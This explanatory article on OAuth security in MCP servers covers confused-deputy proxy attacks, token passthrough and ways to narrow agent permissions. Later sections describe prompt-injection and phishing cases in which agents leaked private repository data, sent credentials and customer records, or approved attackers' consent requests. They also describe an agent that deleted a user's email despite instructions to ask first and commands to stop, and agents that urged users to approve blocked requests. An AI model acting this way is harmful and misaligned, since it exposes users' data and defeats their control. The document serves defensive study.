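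Almost any OAuth server will fail at least one check if the list is long enough, so the finding that every tested MCP server had a flaw doesn't distinguish MCP from other uses of OAuth. The rates of particular flaws are more useful. An attacker could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it in the 2022 study, and at 68% of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested.

This suggests that the tested MCP servers were worse on PKCE, but the comparison is rough. The two studies used different tests and chose their servers differently, and the 2022 percentage leaves out providers that didn't support PKCE at all. But MCP had required PKCE since it adopted OAuth, whereas in 2022 it was still an optional extension for many OAuth clients. Weaker rules are usually tolerated to keep older applications working, and MCP servers had no older applications to support.

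### One approval, many callers

A server can complete the OAuth exchange correctly and still let the wrong program use the access it was granted. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this *caller identity confusion*. Suppose an MCP server signs in to a company's Slack account when it starts and keeps the token. An employee's assistant then uses the server to post messages. If the server doesn't check who is calling, any other program that can reach it can also read and post messages with the same token. An attacker doesn't have to steal the token, and Slack can't distinguish these requests from the assistant's.

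Huang and colleagues examined the source code of 6,137 MCP server projects. Their software traced the path from each tool to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for a check on the caller along the way. If a check's effect was unclear from the code, the software ran the tool to see whether the operation succeeded. In a manual test on 100 projects, the software found more than 90% of the authorization checks, with a false-positive rate below 5%.

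The paper classed 2,846 projects (46.4%) as vulnerable. Its detailed results count 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Of the 5,400 projects with a clear result, about 53% were classed as vulnerable.

The term "caller identity confusion" covers several different failures in these results. In 1,279 projects, at least one tool had no authorization check. Another 1,639 entries are for projects whose checks were incomplete or relied on state the server had saved earlier. Only 242 fit the simplest description, in which the server authorizes once and reuses the result for everyone. Some projects appear in more than one group. Much of the problem is therefore missing access control, and reuse of an earlier approval explains only part of it.

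Popular projects were not necessarily more secure. About 35% of projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, counted as secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer, though the popular group was small. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 widely used MCP-related projects and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

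These percentages describe code, and many of the projects may never run where an attacker can reach them. The attack Huang and colleagues consider requires a server that a user has already authorized and that accepts requests over the network. If only one AI application on one computer can communicate with a server, a shared credential does much less harm. Zhou and colleagues scanned servers that were online, so their figures are a better guide to exposure, but an outside scan can't show how a server handles stored credentials.

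Huang and colleagues blame the developers of these servers, not the MCP specification, which doesn't dictate how a server should store an earlier approval. That seems right for servers that use OAuth over the web. MCP requires a client to send its token with every request, so a server that checks each token can identify the user whose permission the request relies on. The server must then use only that user's access to Slack or any other service it connects to.

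Problems with local servers stem more from the specification. It says that they should take a credential from their environment, and it doesn't require them to identify the caller. This is reasonable while only one application can reach the server. If someone later puts the server on a network, it may keep using that credential for anyone who connects. The developer would then have to add authorization, which is still optional in MCP.

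## What are the confused-deputy and token-passthrough risks?

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it, such as a server that uses one stored credential for everyone who connects. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main example is a proxy server that lets an attacker's client use a permission the user meant for another client. Token passthrough is a different mistake, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it.

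### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about how people used the programming language, and the staff let it write to any file in its own directory so that it could save them. The company also kept its billing records in that directory.

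One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, and it could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from the customer who ran it and from its own permission to write to the directory. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one a request relied on.

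The obvious repairs didn't work well. If the compiler refused to write debugging output to its own directory, it would block people with a legitimate reason to put a file there. If it refused only the billing file, other sensitive files would still be exposed. Hardy reports that the operating system gained a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

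Hardy concluded that systems should use *capabilities*, which combine the name of a resource with permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the output file. A customer who wasn't allowed to change the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. Hardy worked for a company that made a capability-based operating system, but his argument doesn't depend on that product.

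An OAuth access token only partly solves the confused-deputy problem, because it grants permission but the request names the file or message separately. A program that holds several people's tokens therefore still has to pick the right one. In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the security company Semgrep expects AI agents to create many more confused deputies and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

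### Why so many MCP servers are proxies

An AI application could sign users in directly at a provider's existing authorization server if that server let unknown clients register, but few servers do. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization servers the company tested (4%) supported dynamic client registration.

Many providers instead put an *MCP proxy server* in front of their existing service. Someone manually registers the proxy once with the existing authorization server. The proxy then lets AI applications register with it automatically and issues tokens to them. It acts as an authorization server for the AI applications and as an ordinary OAuth client of the existing service.

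Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers, of which 81 (68%) passed users on to another service in this way. The share among all MCP servers may be lower, because the researchers tested only servers that supported dynamic registration, and a proxy is a common way to provide it.

### How approval for one client serves another

Suppose someone uses a proxy to connect a trusted assistant to their accounting service. The official guidance from Model Context Protocol explains how an attacker could later exploit that approval:

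1. The assistant registers with the proxy and receives its own identifier. The proxy sends the user's browser to the accounting service, where the proxy always uses the same client identity.
2. The user approves the request. The accounting service stores a cookie in the browser to remember that this user has approved the proxy.
3. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and gets the user to follow a link that starts an authorization request for it.
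4. The proxy sends the browser to the accounting service under the same identity as before. The service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
5. The accounting service returns an authorization code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token.
6. The proxy issues its own code and sends it to the address that the attacker registered. The attacker exchanges this code for a token that works at the proxy.

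The attacker can now read the user's accounts without ever receiving the accounting service's token, because the proxy uses the token on the attacker's behalf. The user meant to approve only the assistant, but the accounting service recorded an approval of the proxy, which covers every client that connects through it.

Redirect-address checks and PKCE don't stop this, because the attacker registered the address and the attacker's own client made the request.

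The attack needs four conditions at once:

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The proxy has one fixed identity at the outside service | Approval of the assistant doesn't cover the attacker's client |
| Clients can register dynamically with the proxy | The attacker can't add a client automatically |
| The outside service remembers consent | The user sees the service's consent screen again |
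| The proxy doesn't ask for consent to each client | The user sees a page about the attacker's client |

Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack, but the remedies are not equally effective or practical. If the accounting service stopped remembering consent, the user would see a screen naming the proxy, which they already trust, and might well approve it again. The proxy's operator usually can't give each client a separate identity at the accounting service, because the proxy often exists to work around the lack of automatic registration there. But the operator can ask the user to consent to each client, which also shows them which client is making the request.

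MCP has deprecated dynamic registration, but the attack still works against proxies that support it. The attack could also work against a proxy that accepts client metadata documents from any domain. The specification's binding rule requires separate consent only for dynamically registered clients, but a proxy that accepts these documents from any domain should also ask for separate consent.

### The proxy's own consent page

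Under the guidance from Model Context Protocol, a proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved. It checks this list before it sends the browser to the outside service. If the client isn't on the list, the proxy shows its own consent page, which must include:

- the client's name
- the scopes requested at the outside service
- the redirect address, where the result will go

If the user approves, the proxy records the decision for that client alone and only then contacts the outside service. The order matters because the outside service may send the browser back immediately without showing a consent page. The proxy's page may therefore be the only one the user sees, so it has to list the outside service's scopes.

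The client's name is the least reliable information on the consent page, since a dynamically registered client can use any name. The redirect address is a better clue when it is a website, because the attacker must be able to receive the code there, but many of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested didn't show it. Even a good consent page only turns a silent attack into consent phishing, which the user can refuse but might not recognize.

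### Failures and repairs

Obsidian Security reported account-takeover flaws in several companies' MCP servers in July and August 2025, and the companies fixed them in late September. One server, whose operator Obsidian doesn't name, had no consent page. The provider had also turned off consent at its own authorization server because it treated the proxy as a trusted client, so the user would have seen no consent prompt from either server.

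The payments company Square had a consent page on its MCP server, but the server didn't check that the browser in which someone approved a client was the one that completed the sign-in. An attacker could approve their own malicious client and then get a victim to complete the sign-in. Anyone who had previously authorized the server was vulnerable, and the attacker could reach their transaction histories and bank account details.

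To prevent this, a proxy has to tie each approval to one browser. Once the user approves, the proxy stores a random value in that browser and sends the same value with the request to the outside service. It compares the two when the browser returns. If the attacker approved the client in a different browser, the values don't match and the proxy issues no code.

The November 25, 2025 update to the Model Context Protocol guidance covers these failures. The proxy must set the random value only after the user approves, accept it only once and let it expire after a short time, such as ten minutes. If the proxy keeps consent decisions in cookies, it must also use a setting that stops other sites under the same domain from planting their own cookies. Obsidian Security had shown that an attacker who controlled such a site could defeat the comparison.

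Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses of newly registered clients but not those of existing ones, so the attack still worked through older registrations. A company that tightens its registration rules also needs to recheck or delete existing clients.

A similar flaw appeared in FastMCP, a software package for building MCP servers. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), FastMCP's proxy didn't properly verify the user's consent when GitHub returned an authorization code. GitHub skips its own consent page for applications that a user has already authorized, so those users didn't get a second check. Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) includes an April assessment that lists a proof of concept but no active attacks.

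It is unclear how often per-client consent is missing. Zhou and colleagues did not include it in the nine flaws they tested for, though they did check whether users could see the redirect address. *MCP-38* lists the confused deputy as a threat, but its entry comes from the official guidance, so it adds no independent evidence.

### What token passthrough loses

Per-client consent establishes which client the user approved, but a server also has to check which service a token is for. Suppose a company runs a mail service and an MCP server that lets AI assistants search mail, and both trust the same authorization server. If an employee's assistant sends the MCP server a token whose audience is the mail service, the MCP server should refuse it. With token passthrough, the MCP server accepts the token and forwards it unchanged. The mail service then returns the messages because the token has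 the correct audience.

The search works, so the developer may not notice a problem. But the MCP server can no longer reject tokens issued for other services, so a thief with a stolen mail token can use the server to extract data. Going through the server could also get the thief past an IP address restriction that would block direct requests, like the one that protected Okta in the Drift theft, because the mail service probably trusts the server's address.

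The assistant can also bypass the MCP server. The company may have set up that server to allow only searches, or no more than 100 an hour. If the token's scopes permit more, the assistant can use it directly with the mail service, where those limits don't apply. The unnamed server in Obsidian Security's research had this problem. Its tokens contained a key that also worked at the provider's own interface, so an attacker who obtained a token no longer needed the MCP server.

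Passthrough makes logs less useful too:

| | Token passthrough | Separate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Audience of the assistant's token | Mail service | MCP server |
| What the MCP server can record | A request with a token it may not be able to read | The employee and the assistant |
| What the mail service can record | The employee and the assistant, as if the assistant had called directly | The employee and the MCP server |

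If someone copies a thousand messages through the MCP server, the mail service's log may list the assistant as the client, and investigators could then revoke the wrong client's access. Even before an incident, it can be unclear who is responsible for checking tokens, if the mail service's developers assume that the MCP server has checked each one while the MCP server's developers leave that check to the mail service.

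Model Context Protocol therefore forbids passthrough. An MCP server that calls another service must use a separate token from that service's authorization server.

### Naming the service a token is for

An audience check works only if the authorization server has recorded the right audience. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) lets the client name the service where it intends to use the token by adding a `resource` value, usually the service's web address. The authorization server can then restrict the token to that address. This restriction is separate from the token's scopes, which describe what the client may do.

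This matters most when one token covers several services. Suppose an assistant needs to read mail and write to a calendar, and both services use the scope names "read" and "write". A single token with both scopes and both audiences allows every combination:

$$\{\text{read}, \text{write}\} \times \{\text{mail}, \text{calendar}\}$$

The assistant only needs to read mail and write to the calendar, but its token also lets it write mail and read the calendar. Either service could also use the token at the other. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name one service per token. The user can still approve mail and calendar access on one screen, and the client can then use its refresh token to get a separate access token for each service.

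If one company hosts MCP servers for many customers, the address needs to include the part that identifies the customer. Otherwise one customer's token might work at another customer's server.

The Model Context Protocol requires clients to include the resource parameter in both the authorization request and the token request. But RFC 8707 only recommends that authorization servers restrict the token to that resource. If an authorization server ignores the parameter, the MCP server has to verify in some other way that the token is meant for it, or reject the token.

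### Exchanging one token for another

The MCP server in the mail example still needs a token that the mail service will accept. It can get one through token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693):

1. The assistant presents a token whose audience is the MCP server.
2. The MCP server checks the token and sends it to the authorization server, along with its own credentials and the address of the mail service.
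3. The authorization server checks the token and the credentials, and decides whether its policy allows the exchange. If so, it issues a new token for the mail service.
4. The MCP server uses the new token to search the mail.

The authorization server can give the new token fewer scopes and a short lifetime, such as one minute in an example by Jones and colleagues. If the exchange didn't require the MCP server's credentials, anyone who stole the first token could exchange it for tokens to other services.

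Revoking the original token doesn't necessarily revoke the token issued in exchange for it. The standard doesn't link the two after the exchange, so a provider that wants revocation to carry over has to implement that itself. This is much less of a problem if the new token expires after one minute.

### Naming the agent as well as the user

If the new token uses *impersonation*, it names only the employee, so the mail service can't distinguish the program's requests from the employee's. If it uses *delegation*, it names the employee as the subject and the program as the *actor*, the party acting for the employee. The term "delegated access" in the first section covers both.

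Suppose an agent calls the mail service directly and deletes a message:

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who the token identifies | The employee | The employee and the agent |
| What the mail service can record | The employee deleted a message | The agent deleted a message for the employee |
| Can the mail service apply stricter rules to the agent? | No | Yes |

Impersonation is simpler, because the mail service doesn't have to process a second identity, and the authorization server can still limit the token's scopes and lifetime. But delegation suits agents better. If text in an email misleads the agent into deleting messages, a delegated token wouldn't prevent the deletion, but the log could show that the agent did it. With impersonation, the employee might have no way to prove that they didn't delete the messages themselves.

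When the agent works through an MCP server, the token can list both programs, but Jones and colleagues allow the mail service to base its decision only on the current actor, which is now the MCP server. The agent's name remains in the token as history. The company therefore has to enforce a rule such as "this agent may not delete mail" at the MCP server or the authorization server.

McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that many organizations infer who is acting from the client's identifier, which doesn't work if several agents share one client. The draft proposal would identify the actor separately and could label it as an AI agent. Each organization would still decide whether that agent may act for that user.

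*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and checking the list of programs that a request passes through. RFC 8693 allows such a list but doesn't define those rules. Without them, when a log names an earlier program, the last authorization server may have copied that name without verifying it.

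### Isn't forwarding simpler?

Forwarding a token takes less code than exchanging it. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the MCP specification forbids passthrough but leaves developers to work out how a server should call other services for its users. peteski22's *MCP's Identity Crisis* (2025) argues that developers respond by choosing the simplest thing that works. It cites setup instructions for official Grafana, GitHub and Stripe servers, each of which takes a single credential when it starts.

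A shared credential can be worse than a forwarded token. Stacklok's *MCP server authorization for downstream access* calls shared credentials the weakest pattern. Teams often give a shared account broad access so that it works for everyone, and the downstream service can't easily tell which user a request is for. A forwarded token is at least limited to one user's permissions. Forwarding also means the server doesn't have to store a token for every user, and storing those tokens is what made Drift such a valuable target.

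Token exchange keeps both advantages and restores the audience check. Auth0 offers it for MCP servers that call a company's own services, and *On Behalf Of Token Exchange* explains that the new token preserves the user's identity and records the services involved. Token exchange needs more setup than forwarding, but developers can use an existing method.

However, the destination's authorization server must support the exchange. If it doesn't, the MCP server usually needs its own grant there, which makes it a proxy and creates the risk of a confused deputy. Obsidian Security gives the ban on passthrough as one reason companies built proxies, so the ban has led some developers to take on that risk. This isn't a good reason to drop the ban, but developers who follow it may also need per-client consent.

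Forwarding a token is sometimes reasonable. LiteLLM makes a gateway, software that relays requests from AI applications to MCP servers. LiteLLM's *MCP OAuth Passthrough* recommends forwarding a token unchanged only if the client obtained it for the destination server, which still checks the token's audience. If the token is for a different service, the gateway should exchange it where possible. The gateway should never forward a credential that only proves the user's identity to the gateway.

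| Situation | Alternative to passthrough |
|---|---|
| The destination's authorization server supports token exchange | Exchange the user's token for one with the right audience |
| The destination requires a separate grant | Get that grant, and ask for consent to each client |
| A gateway relays requests to another MCP server | Forward only a token issued for that server |
| One person runs the server on their own computer | Use that person's own credential, with as few permissions as possible |

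The second arrangement is the hardest to get right, and it is where Obsidian Security found the account takeovers.

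## What can an agent do wrong with a valid token?

An agent can misuse any permission its token carries, because the model makes a mistake or because something it reads misleads it. Audience checks and per-client consent don't prevent this, because the right client is using the right token at the right service.

### Why an application is only a partial precedent

When someone approves a PDF converter, its developer has already written the code that will handle the user's files. The user may not know what that code does, but it does much the same thing every day. An agent's model chooses its actions after approval, based on the user's instructions and whatever else it reads. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that clicking a button gives ordinary software a clear instruction. An agent may have to work out from a forwarded email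 thread what the user wants and how much authority they meant to give it.

The user also sees less of what happens. In MCP, the model can choose and call tools itself, and *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the model may build requests the user never inspects. Testing the agent beforehand offers limited reassurance. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) observes that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that proves which agent is calling can't guarantee what that agent will do.

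The OAuth precedent still holds in part. Developers can change an ordinary application after users approve it, and consent phishing works because a token doesn't restrict its holder to any stated purpose. With both applications and agents, the user has to trust whoever can influence the software's behavior. For an ordinary application that is mainly the developer, but for an agent that reads email it can be anyone who sends the user a message.

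The resource server can't tell whether an agent's action is what the user wanted. According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026), whether an action follows rules such as a spending limit has a definite answer that a system can confirm afterwards, but whether it matches the user's intent does not, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind. A signed token proves only that someone delegated authority, a limitation that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the "intent gap". According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), the server can't distinguish one action taken with a token from any other that the scope permits.

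Bhatia and Neuman conclude that calling intent "verified" is always a mistake. Their argument is persuasive for vague requests but matters less for plain ones. If a user asks for a summary of their mail, the request itself shows that they haven't asked the agent to email a stranger. The mail service can't check whether the user asked for that email because it never receives the request.

### Asked to summarize, able to send

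Suppose a user lets an agent read and send email in Gmail, then asks it only to summarize the morning's messages. Google's scope definitions determine which other actions Gmail would accept. The last column shows a broader scope, `gmail.modify`, for comparison.

| What the agent does | `gmail.readonly` | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` | `gmail.modify` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves an urgent message out of the summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |
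| Searches years of old mail for bank details | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Emails a private message to a stranger | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Promises a customer a refund | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Moves messages to the trash | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |
| Deletes messages permanently, bypassing the trash | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

If an agent has permission to send email, a misreading can lead it to promise something to a customer or leak information. Without that permission, the agent can't use Gmail to contact anyone, but it can still read too much or produce a bad summary, which can do harm if the user acts on it.

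The user can still let the agent send messages. When refreshing its access, the agent's software could request a read-only token for summaries, and a wider one only when the user asks for a reply. The software should base that choice on the user's own request, because if the model can obtain the wider token at any time, the separation offers little protection once something has misled the model.

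An agent can misuse its access without an attacker's involvement. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) concerns Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, who had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026, Yue reported that it tried to delete her emails although she had told it to ask for approval first. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when its software condensed the conversation to save space. It also continued despite her commands to stop. Yue wrote in a post, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

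Yue's instruction was part of the agent's conversation, so it could disappear. Gmail enforces scopes on its own servers. If the agent had held only a read-only token, Gmail would have rejected the deletions whether or not the instruction was still in the conversation.

### Prompt injection with legitimate access

*Prompt injection* is text that an AI system reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. A model receives both its user's request and the contents of an email as text, and it doesn't reliably tell them apart. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent can therefore try to direct it without holding its token. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

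Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated the problem using GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers connected an AI application, Claude Desktop, to a test account that had a public code repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers posted a malicious one. When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, it gathered information from the private repositories and published it in the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move abroad.

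Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user might have stopped this. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions.

According to Invariant Labs, GitHub had no faulty server code to patch. The account's owner was entitled to read the private repositories and write to the public one. The harm came from doing one after the other, which a scope check can't catch because it evaluates each request separately. Invariant Labs recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need and letting them use only one per session. The company has an interest in this advice because it makes software that enforces such rules, but either limit would have stopped this leak.

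GitHub has since made the attack harder. In August, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for exposed passwords and keys, though this wouldn't catch a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) started removing hidden text from issues by default and added an optional Lockdown mode, which in public repositories withholds material written by people who don't have permission to change the code. Lockdown addresses the May attack most directly, but it also stops an agent from reading bug reports from outsiders, which are a large part of what public issues are for. Lockdown was also flawed, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), because a server with several users ran the checks for all of them with the first user's credentials.

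A second case, closely matching the mailbox example, involved ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read a user's Gmail with their permission. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that the security company Radware found a way to make the agent send personal information from the inbox to an outside website. The user only had to ask for a summary of the day's emails when one of them was malicious. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer would have seen nothing unusual on its own network.

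Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI said by early August that the flaw was fixed, and marked it as resolved on September 3. Radware had no evidence that attackers had used it, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). The data left through a web request, so withholding `gmail.send` would not have stopped the leak. Separating reading from sending works only if it covers every way the agent can send data out.

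Criminals have tried prompt injection too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. This doesn't establish that any of the attempts succeeded.

### Can an agent recognize phishing?

A polite request may be enough for an attacker to misuse an agent's access, without any hidden instructions. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis set up an OpenClaw agent to handle a Gmail inbox filled with realistic but fake business material, including passwords and customer records. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with a generic set of instructions and a strict one that told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

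| Phishing message | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Dan", a team lead writing from an outside address, urgently needs system credentials | Sent them | Sent them |
| A colleague working from home needs the latest customer list | Sent it | Sent it |
| A gift card offer links to a fake website | Opened the site and entered made-up details before recognizing the fraud | Refused |
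| A malicious timesheet application asks for access through Google's real consent process | Stopped before consenting | Stopped before consenting |

In the last case the agent found the redirect address in the request, visited the site and judged it suspicious. Few people would check so carefully, although Varonis gave the agent only partial credit because visiting a phishing site is risky. But the attackers in the first two cases didn't need a new grant, because the agent could already read the mailbox and send from it. It emailed them the credentials and details of 247 customers.

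Varonis concludes that agents are good at spotting technical tricks and poor at judging who is asking. That fits the results, but the test covered only four scenarios in one artificial mailbox, so it can't measure how often agents fail in real offices.

By contrast, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by email failed. The agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal credentials because of an email. If the attempts had been independent and equally skilled, the success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but an attacker who targets one valuable mailbox can keep adapting and needs to succeed only once.

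The models and the jobs both differed. The agent in the challenge could refuse every emailed request for the secret, but an office assistant can't refuse every request for a file, because colleagues have good reasons to ask for files. It has to work out who is really asking.

### When the agent reaches the consent screen

OAuth treats a click on the consent screen as the account holder's decision. An agent using its user's signed-in browser can make that click itself. Hossen (2026) tested this in *The Agent Clicks Approve* with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In the main scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a note on that page directed the agent to a consent screen for someone else's application. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to finish some setup work, and the page supplied an outside address where the service would then send the account's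 billing events.

| Defense | Attack runs | Agent submitted the request | Unauthorized action completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Written policy in the agent's instructions (consent scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 only) | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Check at the service | 70 | 70 | 0 |

When Hossen replaced the malicious note with a harmless one, the agents made no such request in 92 runs. The check at the service compared each request with what the user had named in the task. It also allowed the action in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it. The check worked because the service had the user's task, which it wouldn't have in an ordinary OAuth exchange.

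A blocked agent could still mislead its user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service stopped, the agent wrote in its final report that the user should approve the request. A user who trusted the report might then grant the access themselves.

The 100% success rate is specific to a test in which the site required no login or second confirmation and each scenario used a single note. In smaller tests on a different version of the pages, an older model, GPT-5.4, approved the request in four of ten runs, and in none when the note was less direct. Varonis's agent refused a consent request that arrived in an unsolicited email. Hossen's agents encountered theirs as an apparent step in their work, which may have made it look more legitimate.

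Narrow scopes don't limit a browser agent, because it acts through the user's signed-in session instead of its own token. South notes that such agents bypass the authorization controls on a service's API, and that the service can hardly tell them from the user.

### When agents pass work on

Suppose the mail agent hands long threads to a translation agent that another company runs. If it also hands over its own token, the translator can read the whole mailbox and send from it. The usual answer is *scope attenuation*, which means narrowing the permissions at each step:

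$$S_{\text{user}} \supseteq S_{\text{mail agent}} \supseteq S_{\text{translator}}$$

This prevents the translator from doing more than the mail agent can, but it doesn't ensure that either agent is doing what the user wanted. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no complete method for longer chains. Narrowing a token through token exchange requires contacting an authorization server at every step. Agents can narrow some newer kinds of token without contacting a server. South warns that this makes revocation harder, because a user who revokes the first agent's access has no clear way to immediately cancel the tokens further along the chain.

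An agent can pass on its permissions more easily than its understanding of the task. Bhatia and Neuman consider an agent that sends another company's agent a score for its confidence that an action matches the user's wishes. The recipient can't check the score without the conversation behind it, and sending the conversation would expose private information. They argue that a score alone is worse than none if the recipient simply trusts it. An injected instruction could spread easily, because one agent's output becomes the next agent's input.

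Blocking an agent partway through a chain can also hurt the user. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, an assistant pays a deposit on an apartment and then deals with the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided the apartment was worth the loss of privacy.

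### What narrow scopes still prevent

Scopes can limit damage without judging the purpose of a request or relying on the model to recognize an attack. Gmail rejects a read-only client's request to send mail whether the model made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or believed someone posing as a colleague. The Varonis agent couldn't have emailed the credentials without permission to send. In the Invariant Labs test, a token limited to the public repository would have left the agent with no private code to leak.

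Limiting an agent's access is difficult because people want agents for work that needs broad access. South says that approving a flexible agent's permissions in advance conflicts with giving it the least access it needs. An agent that answers mail has to read and send messages, and if it asks before each one, people will again approve the prompts automatically.

Providers' scopes also rule out some sensible compromises. A cautious user might want an agent to write drafts for the user to review and send, but every Gmail scope that lets a client manage drafts also lets it send mail. Gmail's scopes also can't limit who receives the agent's mail. Varonis recommends blocking an agent's first message to a new address or requiring a person to approve it, but a company that wants this rule has to enforce it outside OAuth.

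## What could replace or supplement scopes for agents?

A scope names a kind of action but not details such as who receives an email. Some proposals would add those details. Others would tie permission to one task, narrow it as agents pass work on, check it at each action, or let an employer decide.

| What the proposal adds | Who writes the policy | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Structured limits, such as a payee and an amount | The service defines the fields and the client fills them in | The limits, on the consent screen |
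| Authority tied to a task | The user writes the task, and a model at each service turns it into rules | The task, and a question about anything outside it |
| Authority that shrinks as agents pass it on | Whoever starts the chain sets the maximum, and each agent sets limits for the next | Possibly only the first approval |
| A check at each action | Whoever designs the organization's access rules | The initial delegation, and sometimes a request for approval |
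| A decision by the employer | Administrators | No consent screen for each service |

### Structured limits

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) lets a client send structured details with a scope or in place of one. Its example is a transfer of €123.50 to "Merchant A", including the merchant's account number. The bank uses these details to ask for consent, and its authorization server and payment service then enforce them.

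Suppose a user wants an agent to pay a repair bill of no more than €200. The client could send the bank this request:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
  "maximumAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "200.00" },
  "maximumPayments": 1
}
```

The last two fields don't appear in the standard's example, which authorizes an exact amount. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave such fields to whoever designs the payment service, so the bank would have to define them.

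| What the agent attempts | General `payments` scope | Structured request |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Merchant A €180 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay Merchant A €250 | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay someone else €180 | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay Merchant A €180 a second time | Allowed | Refused, if the bank keeps count |

The authorization server must reject any request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognize. Otherwise a client could ask for a €200 limit and receive a token without one.

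If the agent misunderstands the task and names the wrong merchant, the bank will enforce the wrong permission. The user is more likely to notice the mistake than with a general scope, because the screen can show the merchant's name and the amount. But a convincing fake invoice could deceive both the agent and the user.

Structured requests are hard to use with unfamiliar services because the standard gives clients no way to find out which fields a service accepts. This matters in MCP, where clients often connect to servers their developers have never seen. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would let services publish this information. It would also let a service that refuses a request return the details the client needs to ask for, much as step-up authorization does with scopes.

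There is also no standard way to compare two structured requests. A server can usually compare scopes by checking whether one list contains another, but it has to know what each field in a structured request means before it can tell whether a new request exceeds what the user approved.

*Beyond OAuth* raises the more basic objection that the client must know every value when it asks for approval. This objection holds when a later value depends on an earlier result, as in "pay a quarter of my credit card balance". But the paper goes too far in arguing that structured requests therefore amount to confirming each call, since a client can list several payments in one request.

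### Authority tied to a task

*Beyond OAuth* proposes treating the user's task as the authorization. In its main example, the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts a rule describing the requests that the bank should expect.
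3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter the figure.
4. The agent asks Chase to make the payment. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000 and calculates the amount itself:

$$\text{permitted payment} = \frac{1200}{4} = 300$$

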